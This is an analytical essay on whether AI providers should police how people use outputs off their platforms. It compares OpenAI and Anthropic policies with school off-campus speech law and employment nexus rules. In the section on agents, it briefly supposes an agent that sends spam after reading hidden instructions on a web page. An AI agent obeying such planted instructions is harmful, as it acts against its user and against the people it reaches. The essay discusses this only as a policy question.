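# How far an AI provider's authority over use should extend beyond its own platform

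## What an AI provider controls and where its platform ends

Companies that offer AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), publish rules on what people may do with them. A company can check whether people follow some of these rules while they are using its service. Other rules cover what happens later, such as when a student hands in an essay or a bank turns down a loan, which the company usually cannot see. How far the company's authority should extend beyond its service depends on contracts and evidence as well as harm. Schools, employers and chat platforms faced similar questions before AI companies did.

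OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report of 8 October 2026, describes a typical case in which an Iranian operation, which the company named “Bogus Bylines”, planted articles under the names of invented journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid deceit and impersonation, so the false bylines made the articles violations. Without them, an opinion piece against American policy is an ordinary request, and a real columnist could have written the same words. According to Langmoen, in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, OpenAI found that the operatives had also used ChatGPT to create the personas, which left evidence of the deceit on its platform. If the operatives had invented the journalists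 elsewhere and asked ChatGPT only for the articles, OpenAI would have had only texts that broke no rule on their face.

### Provider, customer, user

The provider is the company that offers a model or service and sets its terms. A customer is a business or public body that builds on the model or uses it under contract, and a user is anyone who gives the model inputs, directly or through a customer's product. The output is whatever the model produces, such as text, an image, code or an action. The platform consists of the accounts, apps and programming interfaces that the provider runs and can observe. Other companies' software calls the model through the programming interfaces. Off-platform use is anything people do with an output, or anything a user does, that the provider cannot directly observe.

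OpenAI distinguishes a customer from its end users in its *Service terms* (2026), while Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies the term “user” to everyone who submits inputs, from a person chatting in the app to a company that accesses Claude through a cloud reseller.

Under the EU's AI Act, a “deployer” is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional (European Commission, *Article 3*). Writers on AI policy often use the word for the provider instead, since it puts the model into service. In the Act's terms, a bank that screens loan applications with an AI system is a deployer, the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and a teenager who wants help with homework is neither. A firm that integrates a model into its own AI system is a “downstream provider”. Yesiltuna (2026) shows that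 lawmakers settled on “deployer” late, and that an earlier text of the Act used “user”.

A provider's contract covers more use than the provider can observe. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) form a contract that includes its usage policy, and Anthropic also applies that policy to the end users of products that other companies have built on Claude, though it may never learn who those people are. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has no platform in this sense because it has no accounts to monitor or close.

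### Three kinds of off-platform use

A provider can see someone generate an output on its platform, but not how they use it elsewhere. OpenAI could describe one malware developer's work in detail, down to the handling of browser cookies and the small number of accounts that kept refining the same code, but said it could not independently verify anything the developer did off the platform. The requests themselves often look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translating texts, modifying code and creating websites in a “gray zone”, since the same prompt may come from a shopkeeper or a fraudster. The news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's investigators on accounts that made “otherwise innocuous requests” and probably used the results elsewhere for malicious purposes.

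Operators may also use different AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Each provider then sees only part of the operation. Investigators can sometimes uncover more of it by looking beyond the provider's own platform. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they started with AI-written social media posts and searched the open internet, well beyond ChatGPT's logs, to find the website of a supposed expert community in Israel.

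Harmful conduct by a user who has talked to the model about it is a different problem, because the output may play no part in the harm. Suppose a man describes his rage at a colleague and the model gives him the number of a helpline. That output can't help him hurt anyone, but the provider now holds a conversation that may be evidence about him, and it may be the only party that does. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people bring up violence out of fear or anger, in fiction, or to make sense of the news, and that a user who is planning an attack may never mention the target, the means or the time.

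When a model is used inside a customer's product or closed network, the customer stands between the provider and the model's use. If a bank's software sends loan applications to a model, the provider can in principle see the application and the model's recommendation. It cannot see whether a loan officer read the recommendation before the bank refused the loan. On a closed network, such as a military one, the provider may see nothing. But the customer is an identifiable party under contract that can supervise its staff and keep records, unlike an anonymous user with a free account.

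### The tools, from refusal to lawsuit

A provider's responses to misuse can range from refusing one request to going to court. More severe responses generally require the provider to know more.

An AI provider needs only the request and the conversation around it to refuse. Either the model declines or a separate safeguard blocks the output, regardless of who is asking. A mistaken refusal deprives the user of one answer. Anthropic accordingly tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Refusal is weak in the gray zone, where the request gives no grounds for declining.

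A provider sends a warning to an account, so it has to link the conduct to a particular user. OpenAI's listed grounds for a warning include forbidden content, attempts to bypass safeguards, and misuse such as phishing or abnormal traffic, most of which will show up in its own records. Warnings work well on people who did not know the rule, but warning an organised group reveals that the provider has noticed it.

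Throttling limits how fast an account can use the model. It suits conduct that depends on volume, such as spam, and the provider has to recognise a pattern across many requests but doesn't have to determine their purpose. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) mentions the narrower measures of disabling the sharing of particular content and restricting access to a custom version of ChatGPT that a user has built. Suspension cuts off access temporarily. To justify it, the provider needs enough suspicion that leaving the account open during an inquiry looks worse than shutting out a user who may be innocent.

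A ban permanently terminates a user's account. OpenAI tells individual users that it typically warns them or blocks a response, and that it bans for egregious behaviour in “a very limited set of circumstances”. According to its community safety statement, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They decide whether it breaks the rules, suggests that the user may commit violence, or needs closer review, and whether to drop it. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. To do this, the company has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, and people who expect a ban have reason to hide that.

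A referral is a report about a user that a provider makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative. For violence, OpenAI's threshold is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Its reviewers have to predict what a person will do, mostly from text, whereas they could base a ban only on what the person had already typed. Child sexual abuse material requires no prediction because the material is itself the offence, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report it when they detect it. Anthropic also shares information more loosely. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

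A lawsuit requires more of a provider than its other enforcement measures, because the provider must name a defendant, show that the terms bound that defendant, and prove what happened after the output left the service. A court decides the outcome, whereas the provider can use its own judgement for everything from refusing a request to terminating an account.

None of these tools can recall an output. Banning an outlet stops it from generating more articles with the provider's model, but only the outlet can take down those it has already published. A provider's enforcement reach, meaning the forbidden conduct it can detect, attribute and stop, is therefore much smaller than the range of conduct it forbids.

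The companies have also changed how sure they must be before they act. The enforcement clause in an early Anthropic policy began “If we discover”. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two latest versions. The September 2025 text had “If we learn that you have violated”, and the text in force since 12 November 2026 has “If we suspect that you may have violated”. Rijo also noted two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access, alongside throttling, suspension and termination. The warning had appeared in the early policy and has now returned.

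Anthropic's new standard of suspicion is more candid about off-platform use than its old standard of knowledge, because a provider that waited until it knew of a violation would rarely act. But it also makes users bear more of the consequences when the provider is unsure. Mistaking a permitted use or a harmless user for a violation breached Anthropic's old standard but need not breach the new one. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it “reasonably” believes this necessary to protect its service, its users “or anyone else”, which includes people who have never used ChatGPT. A user can still dispute whether OpenAI's belief was reasonable.

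### What the November 2026 policies forbid outside the platform

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November. Many of the rules concern conduct on the platform itself. For example, Anthropic forbids opening several accounts to escape detection and paying with stolen cards, and it can check its own systems for both. Other rules cover conduct both on and off the platform. A user can break the malware rule by creating malware with Claude or by distributing it afterwards. A third group of rules covers conduct that can normally happen only off the platform.

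Most of Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns belongs to this group. It bars users from distributing content through supposedly independent outlets to hide a common source, and from concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion. It also bars them from planting content that misrepresents its origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on. A paragraph praising a product breaks none of these rules in a chat window, but it does if ten websites under one owner publish it as ten separate opinions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company says it had already prohibited this, in rules scattered over several sections.

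A customer can breach some duties by doing nothing. Anthropic lists eleven high-risk areas, including credit, housing, employment and medical care. Before anyone relies on Claude's recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, can go ahead without the review where the law permits. Where Claude controls dangerous equipment without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time. OpenAI's equivalent rule forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including education, insurance and migration, without human review. Both companies use contracts to regulate how customers organise their work, but they have little means of checking compliance, because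 a skipped review leaves no record in the provider's logs.

Anthropic forbids using its products to circumvent the terms of other platforms, so breaking another company's rules can also break Anthropic's. Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules against academic dishonesty or passing off AI-assisted work as one's own, and both restrict training other models on their outputs. OpenAI's restriction includes outputs that somebody "later" uses or supplies for training, so a request that was permitted when it was made can become part of a violation.

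The revision also removed a rule of this kind. Rijo reports that the 2025 version treated automatically generated content for external publication as a high-risk use requiring human review and disclosure of AI, but the new list of high-risk areas omits it. A publisher can now run unreviewed AI articles under its own name without breaking that rule, though inventing authors for them breaks the rules on deception. Anthropic now focuses on whether publishers deceive readers about the source of a text rather than on how they produce it. This focus is easier to defend in principle, but such deception is no easier to detect from inside the platform than the way a text was produced.

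Anthropic's prohibitions are limited to “using our products or services to” do the forbidden thing, and the company adds that they do not categorically exclude any industry. An arms manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll, and a user who commits a fraud in which Claude played no part has not broken the policy. Anthropic may also agree to different limits with certain government customers. OpenAI's prohibitions also mostly concern uses of its services, but it reserves a right to protect “anyone else”, which could allow it to close an account because of what the holder does elsewhere.

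Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in other software with little supervision, make the boundary harder to draw. When an agent posts a fake review on a shop's website, the instruction to post it may pass through the provider's platform, where the provider can see the instruction but not its consequences. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, “including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems”. The clause has no exception for a user who neither knew nor intended what the agent did. Read literally, it covers a user whose agent began sending spam after reading hidden instructions on a web page.

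OpenAI's usage policies have no such general statement about agents. The closest provisions are the rule on high-stakes automation, which covers transactions, submissions and “other steps” as well as decisions, and the restriction on training, which applies even when someone else acts on the user's behalf.

### From approval to monitoring, and partly back

The changelog in OpenAI's policy shows that the company once tried to control use outside its platform by asking developers about it in advance. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. It added detailed case-by-case requirements the next month, and in March 2022 it reorganised the policy around "App Review", under which developers submitted their applications to OpenAI.

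OpenAI then gave up the system within a few weeks. From 25 October 2022, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said it would monitor for violations by automated and manual methods.

Providers learn different things from reviewing developers' application forms and from monitoring their traffic. A reviewer learns what a developer intends to do with the outputs, which is the hardest fact for the provider to recover later. Monitoring covers far more developers than reviewers could, and it catches those who lied on the form or changed their plans, but traffic often doesn't show the purpose of a request.

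OpenAI has brought back prior approval for some uses. Its November 2026 policy requires the company's review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence purposes, and for “model-access intermediaries”, services through which third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. An application that merely runs on a model does not count as an intermediary. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the security rules incorporate approval requirements the company already had, so that part is more a consolidation than a reversal. The changelog gives no reason for choosing these two groups. A plausible reason is that monitoring is weakest there, since an intermediary stands between OpenAI and the people who type the prompts, and a security agency has strong reasons to keep its work from a supplier.

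Anthropic uses advance checks for a different purpose. Security researchers and life scientists can apply to its verification programs for access with adjusted safeguards, because their good-faith requests resemble an attacker's. Both companies ask who the applicant is and what the work is for, in areas where the prompts alone would not show whether a request is legitimate.

### Four answers

Proposals for how far a provider's authority should reach fall into four groups. The narrowest would let a provider police only what happens on its own platform. The second would let it act on outside conduct only where it can prove a nexus, or link, between that conduct and its service. The third would have it act against serious harm wherever it occurs, with whatever tools it has. The fourth would leave lawful use to the customer's judgement and unlawful use to public authorities.

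## Schools and off-campus speech: the substantial disruption test

Public schools in the United States can punish students for some of what they say in class, and courts have spent decades working out how far that power extends off campus. The narrowest of the four answers proposed for AI providers is that authority ends at the edge of the institution. The Supreme Court rejected that answer for schools, although the school in that case lost.

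Courts take the substantial disruption test from *Tinker v. Des Moines School Dist.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1969. In December 1965, schools in Des Moines, Iowa, suspended 13-year-old Mary Beth Tinker and two other students for wearing black armbands to school to protest against the Vietnam War. A district court upheld the ban as a reasonable way to prevent a disturbance. It declined to follow another court, which had allowed such bans only where the symbols "materially and substantially" interfered with discipline. The Supreme Court adopted the stricter standard and ruled 7–2 for the students, according to the South Dakota Humanities Council. Under the test, a school may punish speech that materially disrupts classwork, involves substantial disorder or invades the rights of others. Officials may act before a disruption starts, according to Middle Tennessee State University's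 First Amendment encyclopedia, but they must be able to forecast it reasonably and cannot rely on a general fear of trouble.

### A weekend post and a year off the squad

The Tinker students wore their armbands inside the school, whereas B.L., who sued under her initials together with her parents, posted on Snapchat from a convenience store on a weekend. At the end of her first year at Mahanoy Area High School in Pennsylvania, she had tried out for the varsity cheerleading squad. An incoming freshman made the squad but B.L. didn't, and the coaches offered her junior varsity instead. She posted two images, which about 250 friends could see for 24 hours. In one, she and a friend raised their middle fingers above a caption that cursed school, softball, cheerleading and "everything". In the other, she complained that she seemed to need a year on junior varsity when others didn't.

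Another student photographed the posts, and a coach's daughter showed them to her mother. After talking to the principal, the coaches decided that profanity about a school activity broke team and school rules, and they suspended B.L. from the squad for a year. She apologised, but the athletic director, principal, superintendent and school board all upheld the suspension.

B.L. won in the district court, which found no substantial disruption. The appeals court agreed with the result but reasoned much more broadly that *Tinker* did not apply to off-campus speech. It defined such speech as speech that is outside the channels a school owns, operates or supervises and that nobody would reasonably take for the school's own. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for B.L. but declined to adopt that rule.

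Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote for the majority, listed off-campus matters that a school may still need to regulate:

- severe bullying or harassment of particular individuals
- threats aimed at teachers or other students
- breaches of the rules on lessons, the writing of papers, the use of computers and online school activities
- breaches of school security devices, including material kept on school computers

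Even B.L. and her supporters would have treated speech on the way to school, in remote lessons or on a school laptop as on campus. Breyer did not settle what should count as on campus, and thought the answer might vary with the student's age and the activity.

He then gave three features of off-campus speech that weaken a school's authority over it. On campus, a school stands in for parents who are not there to guide or discipline their child, but in the evening and at weekends the parents can do that themselves. A school also has its own interest in protecting unpopular opinions, because public schools are "the nurseries of democracy". Finally, on-campus and off-campus rules together cover all 24 hours of a student's day. A student who is banned from swearing in class can still swear in the park, but if the school bans that too, the student may not be able to speak that way at all. Courts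 must therefore be more skeptical of off-campus rules, and a school that wants to punish political or religious speech outside its activities has a "heavy burden".

The school had little evidence of disruption. Discussion of the posts took up at most five to ten minutes of an algebra class for a couple of days, and some cheerleaders were upset. When asked whether she had any reason to expect disruption, apart from children asking about the incident, one coach answered "No". A coach also testified that the school had acted because of "negativity" that could affect students, but did not identify anyone it had affected. The school had made no general effort to stop students from swearing outside the classroom, which weakened its claim to be teaching good manners.

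### What parents hand over

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result in a separate opinion, which Justice Neil Gorsuch joined. Alito reasoned that parents who enrol a child consent to hand over some of their own authority, and that courts should ask how much they can reasonably be understood to have handed over. That authority clearly covers homework, online lessons and the school bus, since they extend the school program in time or space. But a school can almost never regulate speech about politics, religion or social relations that is not directed at the school or anyone in it. Most lawsuits involve speech between these extremes. Alito thought hurtful remarks about other students were perhaps the hardest category, because "bullying" is difficult to define precisely enough for a rule about speech.

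Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented alone, would have upheld the suspension. He relied on nineteenth-century American cases that let schools discipline students for speech at home if it had a direct and immediate tendency to harm the school. In a Vermont case, a boy who had gone home from school called his teacher "old" in front of other pupils, and the state's highest court held that the teacher could punish him. B.L.'s posts similarly degraded the coaches in front of other students. Thomas also complained that the majority had announced only one rule, that schools can regulate speech less often when it occurs off campus, and had left the rest unclear.

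His history rests on a teacher's personal authority over children, so it is a poor guide for an institution that people join for a limited purpose. His complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. Lawyers writing on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, noted that the word "nexus" does not appear in the decision, though many of its features resemble courts' earlier tests of connection.

### The test in later cases

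The clearest win for a school since then came from Albany High School in northern California. A student, Cedric Epple, created a private Instagram account and posted pictures of Black classmates on it. According to First Amendment Watch, one showed a basketball player and her coach with nooses drawn around their necks. The account had about 13 followers, but others showed the posts to the students in them. Midpage (2022) reports that the targeted students missed school, their grades fell and they relied heavily on the school's counsellors. The school expelled Epple and suspended another student, Kevin Chen. A federal appeals court upheld both punishments in December 2022. According to Justia's *Kevin Chen, et al v. Albany Unified School District, et al* (2022), it did so because the posts severely bullied particular classmates and predictably reached the campus.

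The trial judge had sorted the students by what each had done. Education Week (2017) reported that he upheld the suspensions of five who had "liked" or otherwise approved of the posts. He threw out the suspensions of four who had only followed the account or commented on posts that targeted nobody, and of one who had only read some posts. A provider that closes a whole cluster of linked accounts has to make the same distinctions, usually without being able to question anyone.

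In *Leroy v. Livingston Manor Central School District* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a school despite a much bigger reaction than the one in B.L.'s case. In April 2021, Case Leroy, a high school senior in New York State, posted a photograph of himself lying beside a car while a friend knelt on his neck, with the caption "Cops got another". A jury was then beginning to deliberate in the trial of the police officer who had killed George Floyd. Leroy testified that he had not noticed the resemblance to Floyd's death. He took the post down after about seven minutes, when angry messages began to arrive, but another student had already taken a screenshot. The school received 23 emails and held an assembly of 15 to 20 minutes. Students knelt in protest for nine minutes, and police officers stayed on the grounds all day. The superintendent suspended Leroy for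 several weeks and barred him from sports, the prom and graduation, though a state court later let him attend graduation.

The judges held that this much disruption did not justify punishing a post with so little connection to the school. They also pointed out that much of the disruption came from how other people chose to respond. If an angry audience were enough to justify punishment, the students with the least popular opinions would have the least freedom to express them. The court concluded that schools may sometimes punish off-campus speech because it is threatening, but not because it is offensive. The judges worried that a loose rule would lead students to avoid controversial topics because they cannot tell in advance how others will take a remark.

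Judge Myrna Pérez agreed with the outcome but thought the case was close and the majority's explanation inadequate. She would ask whether the speech made students afraid in a way that harmed their learning, and whether the speaker was at least reckless about that. Teachers who saw the students the next day could testify to the fear. The three judges on the panel gave two different explanations, which lends some support to Thomas's prediction that courts would be unsure what *Mahanoy* means.

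Students have less protection for what they say at school. In *Supreme Court declines case of Michigan students*, Fritze (2026) reported that the justices had refused to hear an appeal from two middle school students whose school made them take off sweatshirts with the slogan "Let's Go Brandon", a coded insult to Joe Biden. If the students wore the same sweatshirts in town on a Saturday, the slogan would fall into the category of speech that Alito placed almost entirely beyond a school's authority.

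### Fake images of classmates

Sexual images of classmates made with AI are an easier case for schools than Leroy's photograph. In late 2023, Pinecrest Cove Academy in Florida suspended two students for 10 days over AI-generated images of male and female classmates. The Blaze's *2 Florida students suspended from prep school after using AI* reports that the students made the images off campus during the Thanksgiving break and the school called the police. Where and when they made the images matters little under *Mahanoy*. The images showed identifiable classmates who would have to share classrooms with the students who made them, so the images can readily count as harassment of particular individuals.

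Authority does not guarantee that a school will find the facts. When fake nude images spread through a Louisiana middle school in 2025, staff looked for them and found none. Fortune (2025) reports that about 15 minutes after the last check, one of the girls in the images boarded the school bus, saw a boy showing them to a friend, and hit him. According to Education Week's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025), the school expelled her for starting the fight, though prosecutors eventually charged two boys over the images.

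An AI provider can refuse to generate a fake nude of a student, whereas a school usually hears about such an image only once it is circulating. OpenAI bans non-consensual intimate content and any sexualisation of children. A request to undress a photograph of a girl breaks those rules when the user types it, whatever the user means to do with the result, so a provider can enforce them without monitoring what users do off its platform.

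### An essay for homework

Providers' rules against cheating are different, because the same request can be honest or dishonest. Suppose a 16-year-old asks ChatGPT for 1,200 words on the causes of the First World War, changes a few phrases at home and hands the essay in as her own. Her school clearly has authority over this, because Breyer's list includes the writing of papers, and Alito counted assigned essays as part of the school program wherever students write them.

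OpenAI's usage policy forbids "academic dishonesty" but does not define it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* has a narrower rule against deceiving people by claiming that a human alone created AI output, and it allows for educational exceptions. The student probably breaks both rules, but nobody can apply OpenAI's without knowing what her teacher allowed. California State University San Marcos's *Academic Integrity and AI* warns students that what is permitted in one class may be dishonest in another, and that even brainstorming with AI without permission can be a violation. The same ChatGPT prompt could therefore be cheating for one student but not for another.

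The provider's rule adds something in two situations. It gives the model a reason to refuse when the user reveals the purpose, for example by asking for a version that the teacher won't recognise as AI-written. It also gives the provider grounds to cut off a business that uses its model to sell essays, which matters because schools cannot discipline businesses. For the 16-year-old, the rule adds only the risk of a second punishment.

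A student's teacher is much better placed than OpenAI to judge whether she cheated. The teacher set the assignment, knows her earlier work and can ask her to explain the argument in person. OpenAI would have to guess from the request, which might equally come from a teacher preparing a model answer or a student practising for an exam. If 200 of 1,000 essay requests led to cheating, an automated system that caught 80 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of everyone else would flag 160 cheats and 80 innocent people. A third of the resulting bans would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but a provider that cannot see who hands in an essay has no way to find out the real ones.

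OpenAI does have the conversation itself, which the teacher lacks. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* suggests that students share their chats so that teachers can see how they worked, and recommends against relying on software that claims to detect AI writing. A detector that OpenAI tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, and there were signs that it could be harder on students who had learned English as a second language. The advice mentions OpenAI's terms of use only in connection with the minimum age and parental permission, and does not invite teachers to report students to the company. In practice OpenAI leaves the judgement to the school, which seems right.

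A ban would also be a strange penalty for one essay. The school can give a zero, ask for a rewrite or suspend the student, depending on how serious the cheating was. OpenAI cannot mark the essay down. If it closed her account, she would lose her saved conversations and everything else she used ChatGPT for, including work for the class that encourages it. She could also open an account with a competitor that evening and cheat again. A ban therefore deters her only to the extent that ChatGPT is hard to replace, but the harder it is to replace, the more she loses beyond the essay.

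### Why a provider might stop at the edge

Breyer's point about the whole day also supports the narrowest answer for AI providers, perhaps more strongly than it supported B.L. Students go home each day and leave school after a few years, but people can use a general-purpose model for homework, job applications, letters to the landlord and political speeches at any hour and for as long as they like. If a provider's rules cover both what people type and what they later do with the answer, they cover nearly everything people write with its help. As more writing passes through a handful of models, those rules come closer to being general rules about writing that no legislature has passed.

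The user also makes the choice that matters. ChatGPT produced a text that the student could have used honestly, as a model to criticise or a summary to revise from, but she chose to put her name on it. The makers of word processors and calculators never took responsibility for policing homework. OpenAI accepts part of this reasoning. In its usage policy, it states the aim of "maximizing your control over how you use" its tools and says that its rules do not replace the legal, professional and ethical duties people already have. If those duties exist independently, the bodies that enforce them can usually do so without OpenAI's help.

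The worry about caution in Leroy's case also applies to AI users. If they don't know how a provider will classify a request, they may drop lawful ones. For example, a novelist might not ask for help with a character who cheats in an exam. To find out which requests led to misconduct, a provider would also have to monitor its users closely, and honest users would lose privacy.

The argument from user autonomy works only where someone else can deal with the harm. Cheating hurts classmates as well as the cheat, but the classmates can complain to the school, which has the power to act and most of the information it needs. The girls in the fake images had not agreed to any terms and gained nothing from the freedom of the boys who made the images. Public authorities can act in such cases. At Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, two boys admitted to making about 350 images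 that showed at least 59 girls under 18, and a court put them on probation (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). But the court acted after the girls had been harmed, and it cannot make them forget the pictures. User autonomy is therefore a good reason for a provider not to pursue the essay writer, but it does not justify producing the images.

### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

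*Mahanoy* does not bind AI providers such as OpenAI, though they can draw on its reasoning. The First Amendment limits only the government, as ACLU of DC's *Free Speech at School* (2026) explains, and students at private schools generally have whatever speech rights the school's own rules give them. A provider is in the same position as a private school. If it closed B.L.'s account over her Snapchat post, she would have no constitutional claim, though she might have one under the contract.

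Leaving a public school is also much harder than leaving ChatGPT. Pérez stressed that education is compulsory, that nearly 90 per cent of American students attend public schools, and that the alternatives can be too expensive. A user who dislikes OpenAI's rules can switch to Anthropic or Google the same day. This ease of switching is a fair reason to give users less protection than students. But switching helps less when competitors have similar rules, and someone whose school or employer has bought only one service may have no real choice.

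The difficulty of leaving is also one reason schools have off-campus authority. Students who threaten each other on Sunday are required to sit together on Monday. ChatGPT's users mostly never meet, so OpenAI has no classroom to keep orderly and lacks the interest that justifies a school's authority over off-campus speech. An attack on OpenAI's servers would disrupt its service, but a dishonest essay or a successful fraud would not. If the test were applied literally, a provider could hardly ever act on off-platform use, however serious.

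A provider has a stronger claim than a school in one respect. B.L. wrote her post herself on her own phone, and her school contributed nothing to it, whereas OpenAI's model writes the essay. A company may reasonably decline to take part in something it thinks wrong, much as a tutor may refuse to write a pupil's coursework. It may also withdraw its help from someone who keeps asking, but that does not make it responsible for disciplining the student afterwards.

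The test's demand for evidence applies to AI providers better than its idea of disruption does. Connecticut law allows schools to suspend or expel students for off-campus conduct if it violates a publicised policy and seriously disrupts the educational process, according to the law firm Shipman & Goodwin. Providers easily meet a requirement to publish their rules. An equivalent of the disruption requirement would make them show what harm an output did and how their service contributed to it. For a homework essay, they would have to get that evidence from the school.

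## Employers and off-duty conduct: the nexus requirement

Employers that may dismiss people only for just cause must prove a nexus, or link, between an employee's off-duty conduct and the job before they can punish that conduct. An accountant who steals from her tennis club gives her employer reason to worry about its own money. If she gets into a fight at the club instead, the employer has to show how the fight relates to her job.

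The nexus requirement follows from the promise of just cause, which usually comes from a union contract. An employer that has made this promise must give a reason for a dismissal, and the reason has to concern the work because the employer pays for work rather than good character. In *William Scott*, a Canadian labour board explained that an employer under a standard union contract can no longer end someone's job simply by giving notice.

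Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason or none, except a reason the law forbids, such as race or religion. An at-will employer therefore doesn't need to show a nexus between an employee's Facebook post and their job to dismiss them over it. Non-union employers in Canada don't need cause to dismiss someone either, according to Mondaq, so much of the Canadian case law comes from unionised workplaces.

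Some American states protect lawful off-duty conduct even for at-will employees. Colorado generally forbids employers to dismiss people for lawful activities outside work, with exceptions for genuine job requirements and conflicts of interest. New York protects a shorter list that includes legal recreation and some political activities, such as campaigning for a candidate. Limiting protection to lawful conduct can leave large gaps. In 2015, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled against Brandon Coats, a paralysed man whom Dish Network had dismissed over his use of medical marijuana at home. The court held that his use was not lawful because federal law still prohibited the drug.

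### How a federal agency proves nexus

US federal agencies have long been able to remove most established employees "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Civil Service Reform Act*, an agency defending a removal on appeal must show that the employee did what it alleges, that the conduct has a nexus with the efficiency of the service, and that the penalty is reasonable. It must prove the conduct by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not.

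The Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency, hears these appeals, and the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviews its decisions. In *Connecting the Job and the Offense (“Nexus”)*, the Board explains that the employing agency can establish nexus for off-duty conduct in three ways: by a presumption in egregious cases, by proving that the conduct harms job performance or the agency's trust in the employee, or by proving that it interferes with the agency's mission.

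The Federal Circuit has repeatedly accepted the presumption for proven sexual abuse of a child, as in *Graybill v. U.S. Postal Service* (1986). An employee can rebut it by showing that the misconduct did not affect the service. The burden then shifts back to the agency to produce evidence, as a federal appeals court explained in *Abrams v. United States Department of the Navy*.

The Federal Circuit limited what agencies can treat as egregious conduct in *Doe v. Department of Justice* (2009). The FBI had removed an agent who filmed sexual encounters with women without their consent, wrongly assuming that this was illegal in the state where it happened. The Board upheld the removal anyway because the conduct was "clearly dishonest". The court sent the case back, noting that the same standard would cover cheating in a Friday night poker game. Under such a loose standard, employees could not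 know in advance which private conduct might lose them their jobs, and the government could disguise removals made for personal or political reasons.

An employer that relies on loss of trust has to explain it more fully. In *Beasley v. Department of Defense* (1992), an employee had pleaded guilty to aggravated assault and petty theft. Her managers testified that the job gave her opportunities to steal and that about 200 people could be hurt if she became violent at work. Their testimony was enough to establish a nexus, even though nothing showed that her crimes had directly interfered with the agency's mission.

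Off-duty conduct can be linked to the job when it conflicts with the agency's mission, as when a customs officer smoked marijuana while his agency was trying to keep the drug out of the country. *Michael Brown v. Department of the Navy* (2000) is a harder case. Brown managed recreation programmes for Marines and their families at Camp Lejeune. The Marine Corps removed him for an affair with the wife of a major who was deployed overseas with a unit that Brown supported. The Federal Circuit acknowledged that such private conduct would not justify removal in many settings. But witnesses testified that Brown's work depended on the trust of deployed Marines and that commanders would stop using his services.

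None of the families Brown served testified that they would avoid him. Judge Linn, who dissented in *Michael J. Brown v. Department of the Navy*, thought the evidence was speculative or unrelated to Brown's job, which was organising activities rather than counselling. The majority conceded that the Board member who had voted for Brown made some forceful points, but it upheld the removal, partly because a reviewing court asks only whether substantial evidence supports the Board's finding, a lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence.

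### A recycling bin and a gunshot

Two recent decisions show that the seriousness of the conduct and its link to the job are separate questions. Both apply the established test, and neither sets a precedent.

In *Guttenberg v. DHS* (2026), the Federal Circuit upheld the removal of Mark Guttenberg, a deportation officer in Phoenix, over a confrontation with a resident. In October 2020, a burglar took Guttenberg's badge and credentials from his car, and he searched nearby bins for them. A resident swore at him, and Guttenberg knocked over the man's recycling bin and told him he had better get a gun. The resident also accused Guttenberg of throwing the man's sandals onto a roof. The police did not arrest Guttenberg, but the agency concluded that he had lied to them, and later to its own investigators, when he denied throwing the sandals.

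The nexus came from two of his duties. He had to work with officers from other agencies, and his argument with the policeman who responded that night could make this harder. He might also have to testify in court. His agency would have to tell prosecutors about the lie, which could be used to attack his credibility. The agency had suspended him twice before for misconduct, which counted towards the penalty.

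Darlene West, who handled loans for the Small Business Administration in Birmingham, Alabama, won her appeal even though her conduct was much more dangerous. In June 2017, after an argument with her adult son, she fetched a pistol to scare him into leaving, and it went off while he was still in the house. The police charged her with attempted murder, but prosecutors dropped the case. The agency removed her the following year. In *Darlene West v. Small Business Administration* (2025), the Board agreed that her conduct was improper but found no nexus by any of the three routes.

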